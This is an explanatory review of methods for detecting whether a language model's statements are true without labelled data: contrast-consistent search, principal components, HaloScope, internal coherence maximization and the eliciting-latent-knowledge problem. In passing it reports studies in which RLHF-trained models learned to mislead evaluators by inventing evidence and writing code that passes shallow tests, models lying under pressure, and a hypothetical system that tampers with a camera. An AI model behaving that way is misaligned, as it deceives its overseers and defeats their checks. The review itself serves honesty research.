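# Predicting whether a language model's statements are true without labelled examples: methods and their limits

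## What does it mean to predict truthfulness without labels, and why try?

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and computes how likely each possible continuation is. Developers first train it on a vast body of writing, mostly by people, adjusting its internal settings until its predictions match what the writers wrote next. The result is called a base model. Most public chatbots then go through further training, in which people write sample answers or rate the model's own. Because these stages reward matching text and pleasing raters rather than truth itself, language models produce false statements, often fluent ones. Researchers have built detectors to tell true statements from false ones, and some of these detectors are given no correct answers to learn from.

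When asked "What happens if you crack your knuckles a lot?", GPT-3, a large OpenAI model from 2020, answered that you may develop arthritis. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), a set of test questions that some people get wrong, marks that answer as false. This mark is a ground-truth label, which comes from outside the model and records whether the statement is true.

While the model processes the sentence about knuckles, it computes long lists of numbers, layer after layer. These are its activations. A probe is a small classifier that turns them into a single score. The usual kind multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

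p(x) = σ(θ · φ(x) + b)

Here φ(x) is the activations on statement x, θ is the weights, b is a constant and σ is the squeezing function. Finding good weights is routine when researchers have labels. They give the probe many statements marked true or false and adjust θ and b until its scores match the labels. Without labels, they need some other criterion for choosing the weights, and it is far from obvious what that could be.

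Papers in this field often report two measures of a detector's quality, accuracy and AUROC. Accuracy is the share of statements that the detector classifies correctly, which depends on the cut-off chosen. AUROC needs no cut-off and is the probability that the detector scores a random true statement above a random false one. Suppose a detector gives two true statements scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two false ones 0.6 and 0.2. With a cut-off of 0.5, it classifies two of the four correctly, so its accuracy is 50%. There are four ways to pair a true statement with a false one, and the detector scores the true statement higher in three of them, so its AUROC is 0.75. Random scoring would give an AUROC of about 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. An AUROC near 0 means that the detector separates true from false statements very well but scores the false ones higher. Deciding which group is the true one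 is a separate step, called orienting the detector, and it is harder than it may seem.

### Truth, belief and honesty

GPT-3's false answer about knuckles could have come about in two ways. The model may have absorbed the myth, with nothing in its computation contradicting it. Or it may have carried the correct information and produced the myth anyway, because the myth was the likelier continuation of the text. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) call an answer truthful if it matches the world, and honest if it reports whatever the system's own model of the world makes most probable. A system with a mistaken world model is therefore honest when it repeats its mistake, and may say something true by accident when it misreports it.

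In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) measured honesty separately from accuracy. They gave 30 models about 1,500 tasks that pressured them to state a falsehood, and separately asked about the same facts in neutral terms. They scored accuracy by comparing the neutral answers with the ground truth, and honesty by comparing the pressured statements with the neutral answers. No model was explicitly honest in more than 46% of cases. Across 27 models, training compute correlated positively with accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.87) and negatively with honesty (−0.60). Those models are now old and the figures will have changed, but a good score on a test of facts is still little evidence that a model is honest.

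Researchers usually call what a model internally represents as true its "belief", but they define the word differently. Ren and colleagues count a model's answer as its belief if the model gives it without pressure and stays consistent when they repeat the question or ask it indirectly. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of falsehoods told knowingly, concedes that belief is hard to establish in general and accepts several kinds of evidence. One is that the model predicts a training text well when it could do so only by absorbing the claim.

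*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) instead defines a model as knowing a fact to the degree that some scoring method ranks right answers above wrong ones, which is similar to computing AUROC for each question. The study compared scores from a probe with scores from the model's output probabilities, on about 1,700 questions and three models. The probe ranked answers better by a relative 40% on average, ranging from 14% for one model to 57% for another. On 9% of questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong candidate even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. This is good evidence that activations can hold more information than the output reveals, but weaker evidence that label-free methods can find it, because the probe was trained on labelled questions.

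Researchers nearly always grade a detector against ground-truth labels, so the published score measures how well it predicts truth. Even a detector that identified the model's beliefs perfectly would be marked wrong wherever those beliefs were false. A middling score alone therefore doesn't show whether the detector is poor or the model is often mistaken.

### Why labels go missing or go wrong

If labels make the job routine, the natural plan is to collect more of them. For questions like the one about knuckles that works tolerably well. Even there, the outside checkers whom Lin and colleagues recruited disagreed with 6 to 7% of the reference answers, though some of that was probably haste on the checkers' side. Ordinary people, without a source in front of them, repeat misconceptions, and models trained on their writing learn to repeat them too. The best model in the 2021 tests was truthful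 on 58% of the 817 questions, against 94% for a human participant with internet access. Within a model family the larger models generally did worse, as one would expect if they were simply better at imitating people. (Later and still larger models reversed that trend, as Ren and colleagues note.)

Ratings bring a different problem, since a rater can only reward what looks right. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used a standard procedure to train models with rewards meant to stand in for human judgement. They then gave evaluators three minutes to judge an answer about a long passage, or ten minutes to judge a computer program. After training, the evaluators approved the outputs more often, though the outputs were hardly more correct. The share of wrong outputs they accepted rose by 24.1 percentage points for the reading task and 18.3 for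 programming. Without being asked to mislead, the models had learned to cherry-pick or invent supporting evidence, and to write faulty programs that passed the simple tests a hurried person would run. Labels from those evaluators would have marked many convincing errors as true.

People also do some tasks badly however long they take. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) reports that five annotators who judged which of two blog posts a man had written were right 60% of the time. A language model reached 80% with a label-free method, the same as with training on the true labels. The example is a little artificial, because true labels did exist (the bloggers had stated their gender) and nobody could have computed the 80% without them. In the cases that matter most, there may be nothing to check against. A Google DeepMind talk, *Challenges With Unsupervised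 LLM Knowledge Discovery*, describes the difficulty in terms of risk: measuring how well a system performs is becoming easier than finding out why, and developers lack labels for the reasons.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), written for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), gave the problem its standard statement before most of these experiments. It describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what a camera will show after any sequence of actions, and the system carries out the sequences whose forecasts look good to people. Some of those sequences swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. To forecast that the camera will still appear to show the diamond in place, the predictor must represent the tampering in some form. That information is latent,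 meaning that the system contains it but the camera image does not show it.

Christiano and colleagues want to give the predictor a second output, a "reporter" that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. The obvious way to train it is on easy scenes, where people are sure what happened, in the hope that it will also answer correctly on hard ones. Two different reporters would pass that training. The *direct translator* puts the predictor's information about the scene into human terms, and so reports what a person should believe. The *human simulator* predicts what a person would believe after watching the video. Both give the same answers on easy scenes, so training on those scenes can't distinguish them. Their answers differ only when the video would fool a person, which is when the reporter is needed. If the training answers contain even one human mistake, the simulator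 fits them better.

*Prizes for ELK proposals*, which announced ARC's prizes for solutions, describes the goal more modestly as getting honest answers to straightforward questions whose answers are unambiguous and known to the model. At that time, ARC could find a counterexample to every training strategy it had thought of. It suspected that better data alone would not be enough, and that training would have to depend on the model's internal structure as well as its behaviour.

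Friedl and colleagues have since proved a version of that suspicion. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that follow a learnable pattern, every fully capable system ends up simulating the evaluator. If the evaluator is perfect in training but makes mistakes elsewhere, a training strategy that doesn't favour any one of several equally capable systems may still produce a simulator. In their example, a model learns to judge computer code from an engineer's verdicts, all of them correct. It may learn to recognise correct code or to predict the engineer's verdicts, and these give different answers when a bug is too subtle for the engineer to see. Feedback on answers can therefore never by itself guarantee an honest system, though the proof assumes ideally capable systems that share the developers' concepts and does not show how likely the bad outcome is.

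In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed using the logical structure of truth to find what a model represents as true. A statement and its negation cannot both be true, so one might search the model's activations for something that follows this rule, without using human labels. Such a method has no built-in reason to fail on questions people cannot check, so success on questions they can check is some evidence that it works on the others. That evidence is weaker if present models mostly represent what people would say. A detector could then do well on checkable questions by finding a simulated human opinion, and nobody would notice until that opinion was wrong.

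### How unsupervised is "unsupervised"?

A strictly label-free method uses no labels to fit the detector, choose its settings or decide which of its outputs means "true". Few published results meet that standard. Burns and colleagues fit their probe without labels, but the fit only divides the answers into two groups. To decide which group meant "true", they tried both options on the test questions and kept the more accurate one. That choice takes a single bit of information from the labels, but it means that their reported accuracy on a test set could never fall below 50%, whereas the ordinary methods they compared it with had no such floor. (They describe a way to orient the probe without labels in an appendix.) Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, likewise orient their unsupervised probes in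 whichever direction gives the higher AUROC. They also read activations from the layer that had worked best on a labelled set of mathematics problems. These choices are defensible in an experiment, but neither could be made this way on a real task without labels.

Using a small labelled "support set" departs further from working without labels. The method in *Training-free Truthfulness Detection via Sparse MLP Value Vectors* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is "training-free" in that it adjusts no weights. But it still learns from labels, because it uses 30 labelled questions to select, from a very large number of internal components, the ones whose activity best tracks the right answer.

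Easy-to-hard generalization uses plenty of labels from a simpler task. For instance, Canavan and colleagues train one probe on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger, then apply it to worked solutions of school mathematics problems. Such labels are reliable and easy to obtain, but Christiano and colleagues had already criticized in detail the hope that the result carries over to the harder task.

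Methods that use no truth labels still rely on human judgement through pretraining. Nobody labels a base model's training text as true or false, but people wrote most of it and the model predicts what people write, so it reflects human opinion before any detector is applied. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) sensibly treats the search for coherent answers as unsupervised and the full training pipeline around it as semi-supervised. Assistant models carry still more human judgement from the ratings in their later training, which Canavan and colleagues avoid by using only base models. Researchers also supply knowledge without labels, such as through the wording of the question or the rule that two different answers to one sum cannot both be right.

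Label-free methods fall into three families. The first reads a model's activations. Contrast-consistent search, for example, looks for a probe that gives a statement and its opposite confident, opposite scores. The second searches for coherent labels. Internal coherence maximization, the method from Wen and colleagues behind the blog-post result, looks for a set of true/false labels that contain no contradictions and that the model can predict from one another. The third asks a model the same question many times and treats a wide spread of meanings among the answers as a sign of error.

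## How can truth be read from a model's activations without labels?

Contrast-consistent search (CCS), which Burns and colleagues based on the logic of negation, is still the method that other researchers modify or compare their own detectors with.

### Contrast-consistent search, step by step

CCS starts from questions with two possible answers, such as whether the film review "I loved this movie" is positive or negative. The researcher makes two copies of the review and question, and ends one with "positive" and the other with "negative". These two texts form a contrast pair. One is true and the other false, but the researcher doesn't need to know which. For a yes-no question, the endings are "Yes" and "No". Below, x⁺ is the text with the first answer and x⁻ is the text with the second.

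The language model then processes both texts, and the researcher records its activations for each. Burns and colleagues normally took them from the last layer, at the last token (a token is a word or a fragment of one). The model has by then processed the question and the proposed answer, so the activations can reflect whether the answer fits the question.

Within each pair, the activations differ for two reasons: the texts have different endings, and only one of them is true. A probe could easily latch on to the endings. If it gave 1 to every text ending in "Yes" and 0 to every text ending in "No", its probabilities would be perfectly confident and perfectly opposite, and it would carry no information about any of the questions. CCS therefore computes the average activations of all the "Yes" texts, μ⁺, and of all the "No" texts, μ⁻, and subtracts each average from its own group:

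φ̃(x⁺) = φ(x⁺) − μ⁺ and φ̃(x⁻) = φ(x⁻) − μ⁻

Suppose that one of the activations is 6 for a true "Yes", 4 for a false "Yes", −4 for a true "No" and −6 for a false "No". Its sign depends only on whether the text ends in "Yes" or "No". If "Yes" is the right answer to half the questions, the "Yes" texts average 5 and the "No" texts average −5. Subtracting each group's average from its own texts leaves +1 for every true text and −1 for every false one. Burns and colleagues used balanced datasets throughout, and *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* shows that the method can fail on imbalanced ones.

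The probe itself has the same form as one trained on labels. What replaces the labels is a pair of penalties, or losses:

consistency loss = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]²

confidence loss = min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The consistency loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. The confidence loss is small when at least one of the two is close to 0. For example, if the probe gives a pair the probabilities 0.9 and 0.2, the second implies 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 for the first answer. This is 0.1 away from 0.9, so the consistency loss is 0.1² = 0.01. The smaller probability is 0.2, so the confidence loss is 0.2² = 0.04, and the total for the pair is 0.05.

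Neither loss would be enough alone. A probe that always gave 0.5 would have no consistency loss, but its confidence loss would be 0.25 on every pair. A probe that always gave 0 would have no confidence loss, but its consistency loss would be 1, the largest possible. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them in small steps to reduce the sum of the two losses, averaged over all pairs. Burns and colleagues repeated this from ten random starts and kept the probe with the lowest loss, a choice that requires no labels.

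To answer a question, CCS averages the two estimates of the probability that the first answer is right:

½ [p(x⁺) + (1 − p(x⁻))] = ½ (0.9 + 0.8) = 0.85

Questions with an average above 0.5 go in one group and those below 0.5 in the other, but this doesn't determine which group corresponds to "true". Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang, in *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model*, use the logic of "and" statements to determine this without labels.

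The confidence loss rewards probabilities near 0 but not near 1. Probabilities of 0.1 and 0.8 are as consistent and decisive as 0.9 and 0.2, yet their confidence loss is 0.01 instead of 0.04. *Challenges With Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* corrects this asymmetry by squaring the smallest of four numbers, the two probabilities and their distances from 1, which gives 0.01 in both cases. The paper also raises a more serious objection by proving that any yes-or-no property of the questions can reach the lowest possible loss, so only experiments can show whether CCS finds truth.

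### The original results

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six language models and ten datasets, which covered sentiment, topics, logical inference, story endings and common sense. They compared it with a simpler label-free method, which prompts the model with the question and takes the answer it makes more probable. Models often favour one answer whatever the question, so the researchers calibrated this baseline by moving the cut-off until each answer was chosen half the time. Calibration raised the baseline's average accuracy from 62.8% to 67.2%. CCS reached 71.2%, and a probe trained on labels reached 83.7%. These averages exclude one of the six models, T0, which its developers had trained on nine of the ten datasets.

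| Model | Calibrated prompting | CCS | Labelled probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3% | 62.1% | 79.8% |
| DeBERTa | 76.3% | 78.5% | 86.1% |
| GPT-J | 56.0% | 61.7% | 78.1% |
| T5 | 58.8% | 71.5% | 84.6% |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4% | 82.1% | 89.8% |
| Mean | 67.2% | 71.2% | 83.7% |

More than half of the four-point gain comes from T5, and the average gain across the other four models is under two points. CCS was also scored with whichever orientation was more accurate on each test set, which favoured it. But its accuracy varied less with the wording of the question, with an average standard deviation of 3.2 points across wordings, compared with 6.1 for calibrated prompting.

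The labelled probe reads the same activations as CCS and has the same simple form, so its accuracy is a useful upper limit for CCS, which missed a good deal of what a linear probe can find. CCS falls 16 points short on GPT-J, the only one of the five models built purely to continue text from left to right, as most current chatbots are. Bashkansky and her co-authors also start from CCS's poor performance on models of this kind, though they report improving it. All of these models are now small and old, so the figures are best read as a record of earlier models.

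"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" tested whether CCS still works when a model's output is wrong. Before each real question, it placed a series of questions with absurd answers (the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon; there are 3 squigs in a bonk), meant to make the model imitate them. With UnifiedQA, calibrated prompting's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS's went from 82.1% to 83.8%.

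That is an encouraging result for one model. The prefix hardly affected most of the others, and with DeBERTa, CCS lost more accuracy than prompting did, falling from 78.5% to 75.4% while prompting lost less than a point. It is also unclear whether the prefix misled UnifiedQA or merely confused it, because a prefix with correct answers had a similar effect. The robustness of CCS also depended on which part of UnifiedQA the activations came from. The UnifiedQA figures above come from its encoder, which processes the input. With activations from the decoder, which produces the output, CCS fell from 81.0% to 73.5%, almost as far as prompting did. The later stages of the computation seem to follow the output more closely, and a probe there shares the output's errors.

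A different experiment gives better evidence that CCS does more than repeat the model's output. Burns and colleagues took a version of DeBERTa trained only to fill in blanks, gave it product reviews with no blanks to fill, and placed the candidate answer early in the text instead of at the end. There was then little reason to expect the model's output at the last token to relate to the answer. Prompting, adapted to this set-up, was right 71.6% of the time, while CCS was right 93.7% of the time. However, judging sentiment in product reviews is about the easiest task in the collection.

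The researchers also had to rule out that the probe had learned some quirk of one dataset, such as which of its two answers tends to be correct. They trained CCS on each dataset and tested it on all the others, including ones with different answer words. A probe trained on Amazon reviews alone averaged 71.8% across the datasets, slightly more than the 71.2% from training on each dataset separately. They recomputed the group averages for every new dataset, so only the direction in the activations carried over, not the whole detector. Still, a quirk of product reviews would be unlikely to help the probe judge story endings. We would expect this result if the models had a general representation of something close to truth, such as whether an answer fits its question.

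### Simpler detectors on the same pairs

CCS uses the two halves of a pair through its losses. A more direct way is to subtract one from the other:

d = φ̃(x⁺) − φ̃(x⁻)

The difference d largely cancels out whatever the two texts share, such as the film under review or their length. What remains should mostly reflect that one text is true and the other false. If the model represents truth along a single direction, d points one way when x⁺ is true and the opposite way when x⁺ is false. Over many questions, the differences then vary most along that direction.

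Principal component analysis is a standard way to find the axis along which a set of points is most spread out, called the top principal component. The detector projects each difference onto this axis and sorts the questions by whether the result is positive or negative. This method doesn't require designing a loss function, and its answer doesn't depend on a random starting point.

Two-cluster k-means instead looks for two groups directly. It starts by placing two centres among the differences. It then assigns each difference to the nearer centre, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats these two steps until the groups stop changing. Burns and colleagues tried a related method, which searches for a direction along which the differences fall into two tight, well-separated groups.

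Like CCS, all of these methods still need orienting afterwards.

### What does the work?

In the original experiments, the top principal component averaged 70.1% accuracy and the search for two bunches 70.2%, against 71.2% for CCS. *Challenges With Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* cites a reanalysis in which the simpler methods reach roughly 97–98% of CCS's performance. Such ratios make the simpler methods look slightly better than they are, because guessing already gives 50%. Counting only accuracy above chance, the top principal component achieves about 95% of what CCS does. This suggests that most of CCS's accuracy comes from the contrast pairs and the subtraction of averages, and rather little from the losses that gave the method its name.

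*Challenges With Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* compares CCS with principal components and k-means on Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. The two simpler methods did as well as CCS or better across the model's layers, and at the layer used for the main experiments their results varied less between random starts. In every combination of model and dataset, CCS and the top principal component gave the same answer more often than would be expected if their errors were independent. For example, two independent detectors that are each right 80% of the time would agree on 68% of questions, with both right on 64% and both wrong on 4%.

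Agreement above that level is a low bar, though. Some questions are harder than others, and any two reasonable detectors that use the same activations will tend to fail on the same ones. The study also describes principal component analysis as ignoring the consistency of truth entirely, and this is not quite right. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, draw attention to a simple identity. Write s⁺ and s⁻ for the scores of the two texts along some direction, before any squeezing. The spread that the top principal component maximizes is then

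Var(s⁺ − s⁻) = Var(s⁺) + Var(s⁻) − 2 Cov(s⁺, s⁻)

The two variances are large when scores lie far from zero, which is a form of confidence, and the covariance is negative when one score rises as the other falls, a form of consistency. Taking differences within pairs therefore builds both requirements into the simpler method. The near-tie shows that researchers can do without a special loss function, but negation may still contribute.

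Schouten and Bloem also tested the two parts of the CCS loss separately, using Meta's Llama-2-7b and five datasets on which CCS does well. Average accuracy was between 81% and 100%, depending on the dataset, with only the confidence loss, and between 60% and 70% with only the consistency loss. This is surprising because the stated purpose of the confidence loss was just to stop the probe from answering 0.5 to everything. When they tried preventing that by other means, such as fixing the length of the weight vector, accuracy stayed low.

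Their explanation is that the consistency loss is easy to satisfy along directions where the activations hardly vary. Both texts of every pair then get a probability near 0.5, so the two add up to 1 whatever the texts say. The confidence loss pushes the probe towards directions where the activations vary a lot. The researchers found this pattern when they compared the fitted probes with the main axes of variation in the data. With the confidence loss alone, the probe lay close to the top axis, while with the consistency loss alone it had almost no component along the leading axes.

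A preference for high variance helps only if truth is among the things that vary most. It usually is at the token that states the answer, because the texts differ only in their answers. Schouten and Bloem also took activations one token later, at the full stop. There the top principal component's score fell to 56% on comparisons, 51% on cities and 53% on Amazon reviews, while the median CCS probe scored 92%, 98% and 93%. The information was still present, along the second principal component for cities and Amazon reviews and the fourth for comparisons. The simpler method is therefore nearly as good at the answer itself, where Burns and colleagues mostly looked, but can fail badly one token later.

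### Refinements of the search

The variance terms in the identity above reward any direction with a lot of spread, whether or not the two scores in a pair are opposite, so one of the methods that Schouten and Bloem propose drops those terms and keeps the covariance. It multiplies the two scores in each pair, s⁺ · s⁻, and finds the direction of fixed length that makes the sum of these products as negative as possible. Scores of 3 and −3 contribute −9, while scores of 0.1 and −0.1 contribute almost nothing, so trivial consistency is no longer rewarded. Standard linear algebra gives the exact solution, without random starts. On the three datasets where the top principal component had failed at the full stop, this method scored 93%, 99% and 93%. Where CCS's results varied between starts, the new method's accuracy fell between CCS's best and worst.

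The calculation produces a ranked list of directions, each with a number for how strongly it contrasts the pairs. If one number is much larger than the rest, the pairs probably differ in only one respect, but if several are of similar size, they differ in more than one. Schouten and Bloem found several numbers of similar size on the datasets where CCS was unreliable. One of these was COPA, in which the model must choose the likelier cause or effect of an event. The top direction predicted the right choice only 53% of the time. Its most extreme examples showed that it separated unpleasant alternatives from pleasant ones, such as dinner guests who went hungry from guests who were gracious. The second direction was right 70% of the time. A user without labels could see the similar numbers and the extreme examples but not the 70% accuracy, so they could more easily tell that the top direction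 might be unreliable than identify a better one.

Other papers change different parts of the method. Fry, Fallows and colleagues, in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, propose a loss with an adjustable setting. At one value it gives a probe with nearly the same weights as CCS, and at another it gives somewhat higher test accuracy, a result they call tentative. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) changes the subtraction step by sorting the activations into clusters and normalizing within each cluster, to remove prominent differences other than the "Yes" or "No" at the end. *Unsupervised Contrast-Consistent Ranking with Language Models* (2023) extends the approach from yes-no questions to ranking items, again with a linear probe and no labels.

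### Checking a probe against reversed statements

In *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026) adapt CCS to test whether a CCS probe stays coherent when a statement is replaced by its opposite, rather than to improve accuracy. They use pairs of claims, one harmful and one safe, such as "Women are too emotional to lead" and "Women are effective leaders in many fields". In some pairs the two claims are worded independently, and in others they differ by the word "not". Each claim appears once with "Yes" and once with "No", so the probe gives four probabilities per pair.

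From these the researchers compute two measures. The first, polar consistency, compares agreement with one claim to rejection of the other. The two should match, so the ideal value is close to zero, and a negative value means that the probe's preference reverses between the "Yes" and "No" versions. The second, the contradiction index, estimates how far the probe accepts both claims or rejects both:

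CI = p(safe, Yes) · p(harmful, Yes) + p(safe, No) · p(harmful, No)

Suppose the probe gives the safe claim 0.92 with "Yes" and 0.08 with "No", and the harmful claim 0.14 with "Yes" and 0.86 with "No". The index is then (0.92 × 0.14) + (0.08 × 0.86), or about 0.20. If the "Yes" values were instead 0.85 and 0.88, the index would be about 0.77, which indicates a clear contradiction.

Sadiekh and her colleagues applied this to 16 models with between 110 million and 9 billion parameters. In models with at least 2 billion parameters, the probe separated harmful from safe claims with at least 75% accuracy in 28% of layers, compared with 1.6% in smaller models. Models with further training on instructions or safety tasks had higher accuracy and fewer contradictions than the versions without it. The control replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt", which keeps the extra word but removes the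 opposition. In the larger models, this changed the two measures by 0.27 and 0.32 on average, whereas changing the type of pair changed them by only 0.03 and 0.07. The probes were evidently responding to the meaning of the negation and not just to an extra word.

These results are fairly weak evidence about truth. The researchers' own simulated examples show that a probe that consistently favoured the harmful claims would score almost as well on both measures as one that favoured the safe ones. The comparison also includes only layers where the probe reached at least 62.5% accuracy, and finding those layers requires labels. Among the larger models, the median contradiction index was 0.41 where the probe was at least 75% accurate, which is not much better than the 0.50 a probe would get by answering 0.5 to everything.

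### Starting from the model's own answers

Contrast pairs suit questions with two fixed answers, but people mostly use language models to write free text. *HaloScope* (Du, Xiao and Li, 2024) uses an unlabelled mix of true and false free-text answers that a model has already given. Such answers are easy to collect because any deployed chatbot produces them in normal use.

With no pairs to compare, HaloScope needs a different assumption about how truth shows up in the activations. It assumes that false answers are a minority and that their activations lie unusually far from the average along a few directions. The method records the activations at the last token of each answer, subtracts the overall average and computes the k directions along which the whole collection varies most. The score of an answer with centred activations f is

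ζ = (1/k) Σ σⱼ (f · vⱼ)²

where v₁ to vₖ are the directions and σⱼ weights each one by how much the collection varies along it. The square means that distance counts and the side does not. Answers that score above a threshold become provisional examples of falsehood, and the rest provisional examples of truth. A small neural network then trains on these provisional labels and serves as the detector. The assumption thus takes care of orientation as well, for as long as it holds: the outlying answers are the false ones.

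On TruthfulQA, with the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, HaloScope had an AUROC of 0.786. The same kind of classifier trained on ground-truth labels for all the answers scored 0.810. CCS scored 0.613 when trained on human-written answers and 0.680 when trained on the model's own. On three other question sets, HaloScope scored between 0.764 and 0.940, ahead of both versions of CCS on all three. Du and colleagues counted an answer as true if an automatic measure found it similar enough to a reference answer, so some of the ground-truth labels are doubtful. With a different similarity measure, HaloScope scored 0.742 on TruthfulQA.

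HaloScope trains on unlabelled examples, but Du and colleagues used 100 questions with known answers to choose the layer, the number of directions k and the threshold. They also reserved a quarter of TruthfulQA for testing, which left only 512 unlabelled questions for training. Adding up the scores from all layers, instead of using the best single layer, lowered the AUROC from 0.786 to 0.658, below that of CCS trained on the same answers. A classifier trained on just those 100 labelled answers would be a more revealing comparison than one trained on labels for everything, because it would show how much the unlabelled answers add.

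The directions themselves transfer fairly well to another dataset. Directions taken from answers to TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, still scored 0.763 on TruthfulQA. But Du and colleagues warn that the detector performs worse when the text it judges differs drastically from the text it learned from.

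## How can a model label a whole dataset by its own coherence?

Internal coherence maximization (ICM), which Wen and colleagues introduced in 2025 and revised in January 2026, uses a model's predictions to score all the labels in a dataset together. Contrast-consistent search instead uses the model's activations and compares each statement only with its negation.

ICM relies on base models' ability to pick up a task from examples. Suppose a prompt lists several claims, each followed by "True" or "False", and ends with a new claim. If the labels in the list match the facts, the model will tend to label the new claim correctly too. If the labels follow no pattern that the model recognizes, its prediction will be much less certain. ICM can therefore compare sets of labels without knowing any correct answers. It favors sets in which the model can predict each label from the others.

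### Scoring a set of labels

Let D be a set of N items, where xᵢ is the text of an item and yᵢ is its provisional label. The first part of the score is mutual predictability:

P(D) = Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other items and their labels)

To compute one term, the researcher puts the other N − 1 items and their labels into the prompt, adds item i without its label, and records the probability the model gives to yᵢ. The logarithm of this probability is 0 when the model is certain of yᵢ and negative otherwise, so a sum close to 0 means every label is easy to predict from the rest.

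Unfortunately, giving every item the same label also produces a sum close to 0. After fifty claims marked "True", a model will predict "True" for the next claim almost regardless of its content. ICM therefore subtracts a penalty for contradictions:

I(D) = Σᵢ Σⱼ c(i, j)

Here c(i, j) is 1 if the labels of items i and j contradict each other and 0 if they don't. The researchers write the rules for this themselves, and the rules are simple. Two solutions to a mathematics problem cannot both be true if their final answers differ, and "A is better than B" cannot be true together with "B is better than A". These rules contain no information about which solution or which comparison is right. The full score is

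U(D) = α · P(D) − I(D)

where α sets the balance between the two parts.

This example uses four claims: (1) the Nile is longer than the Thames, (2) the Thames is longer than the Nile, (3) Everest is higher than Ben Nevis, and (4) Ben Nevis is higher than Everest. Exactly one claim in each pair is true. The probabilities in this table are invented, and α is 1. The double sum counts each contradictory pair twice.

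| Labels for claims 1 to 4 | Probability of each label given the other three (invented) | P(D) | I(D) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, False, True, False | 0.90 | −0.42 | 0 | −0.42 |
| False, True, False, True | 0.70 | −1.43 | 0 | −1.43 |
| True, False, False, True | 0.40 | −3.67 | 0 | −3.67 |
| True, True, True, True | 0.95 | −0.21 | 4 | −4.21 |

The first labelling, which is correct, scores highest. The second is just as coherent but reverses every label. It scores lower because a base model already associates the word "True" with true claims, which is how ICM can tell which way round the labels should go without labelled examples. The third contains no contradictions, but it is right about rivers and wrong about mountains, so the model can't find a single pattern that fits all the labels. The fourth is the easiest to predict, and only the penalty keeps it from scoring highest.

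Wen and colleagues started with α = 50 and sometimes reduced it to 20 or 30 when the search rejected too many labels. With α = 50 and the formula as printed, each contradictory pair lowers the score by 2 points, while a fall in one label's probability from 0.95 to 0.90 lowers it by 2.7. The all-"True" labelling would then score −14.3, higher than the correct labelling's −21.1. This is consistent with the researchers' report that maximizing the score alone left many contradictions. Their search also tries to repair contradictions as it goes.

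### Searching for the best labels

With 256 items and two possible labels, there are about 10⁷⁷ labellings, far too many to score. ICM instead builds up a good one step by step:

1. Choose a few items at random, typically eight, and give them random labels.
2. Draw another item. It can be one that already has a label, so that the search can correct early mistakes.
3. Give this item the label that the model finds most probable, given the items labelled so far.
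4. Look for contradictions. For a contradictory pair, try every consistent combination of labels and adopt the best one if it raises the score.
5. Compute the change in the score, Δ. If the score has risen, keep the new labels. If it hasn't, keep them anyway with probability exp(Δ/T), and otherwise go back to the previous labels.

The number T, called the temperature, starts at 10 and falls slowly as the search continues. At first, the search accepts a drop of 5 points with a probability of 61%. After 1,000 steps, T is about 1.3 and the probability is 2%. Accepting some bad steps early helps the search leave a mediocre labelling that no single change would improve. This technique, called simulated annealing, is common in other kinds of optimization.

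When Wen and colleagues deliberately started the search with eight wrong labels, accuracy on TruthfulQA fell only moderately, because the search later corrected many of them. Starting with random labels on every item was worse, because the search often got stuck. The consistency rules mattered more on some tasks than on others. Without them, the search almost always ended up giving every item in the Alpaca dataset the same label, but this rarely happened on TruthfulQA.

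### Results

Wen and colleagues tested ICM on three main tasks. The first was judging whether solutions to school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset are correct. The second was judging answers to TruthfulQA's questions about common misconceptions. The third was judging which of two assistant responses to a request from the Alpaca dataset is more helpful and harmless. They used base versions of Meta's Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters for mathematics and 70 billion for the other two tasks. ICM labelled between 2,000 and 2,600 training items, and they then trained the same model on those labels and measured its accuracy on new items. The table also includes the author-gender task, on which people were right 60% of the time.

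| Task | ICM labels | Ground-truth or human labels | Labels from GPT-4o | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (GSM8K) | 77.0% | 78.1% | 75.1% | 67.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 90.9% | 92.0% | 81.9% | 63.0% |
| Alpaca | 68.0% | 65.5% | 65.2% | 53.0% |
| Author's gender | 79.7% | 80.5% | 77.0% | not tested |

Without any examples or training, the base models were right about 48% of the time in mathematics, 60% on TruthfulQA and 50% on Alpaca, so the gains are large. The results are also close to those achieved with ground-truth labels. Wen and colleagues thought this was too good to be true, and one of them repeated the work with separate code and a different model to check that no labels had leaked into the training. The comparison with CCS gives CCS an advantage, because it uses the best layer and the better orientation for each dataset.

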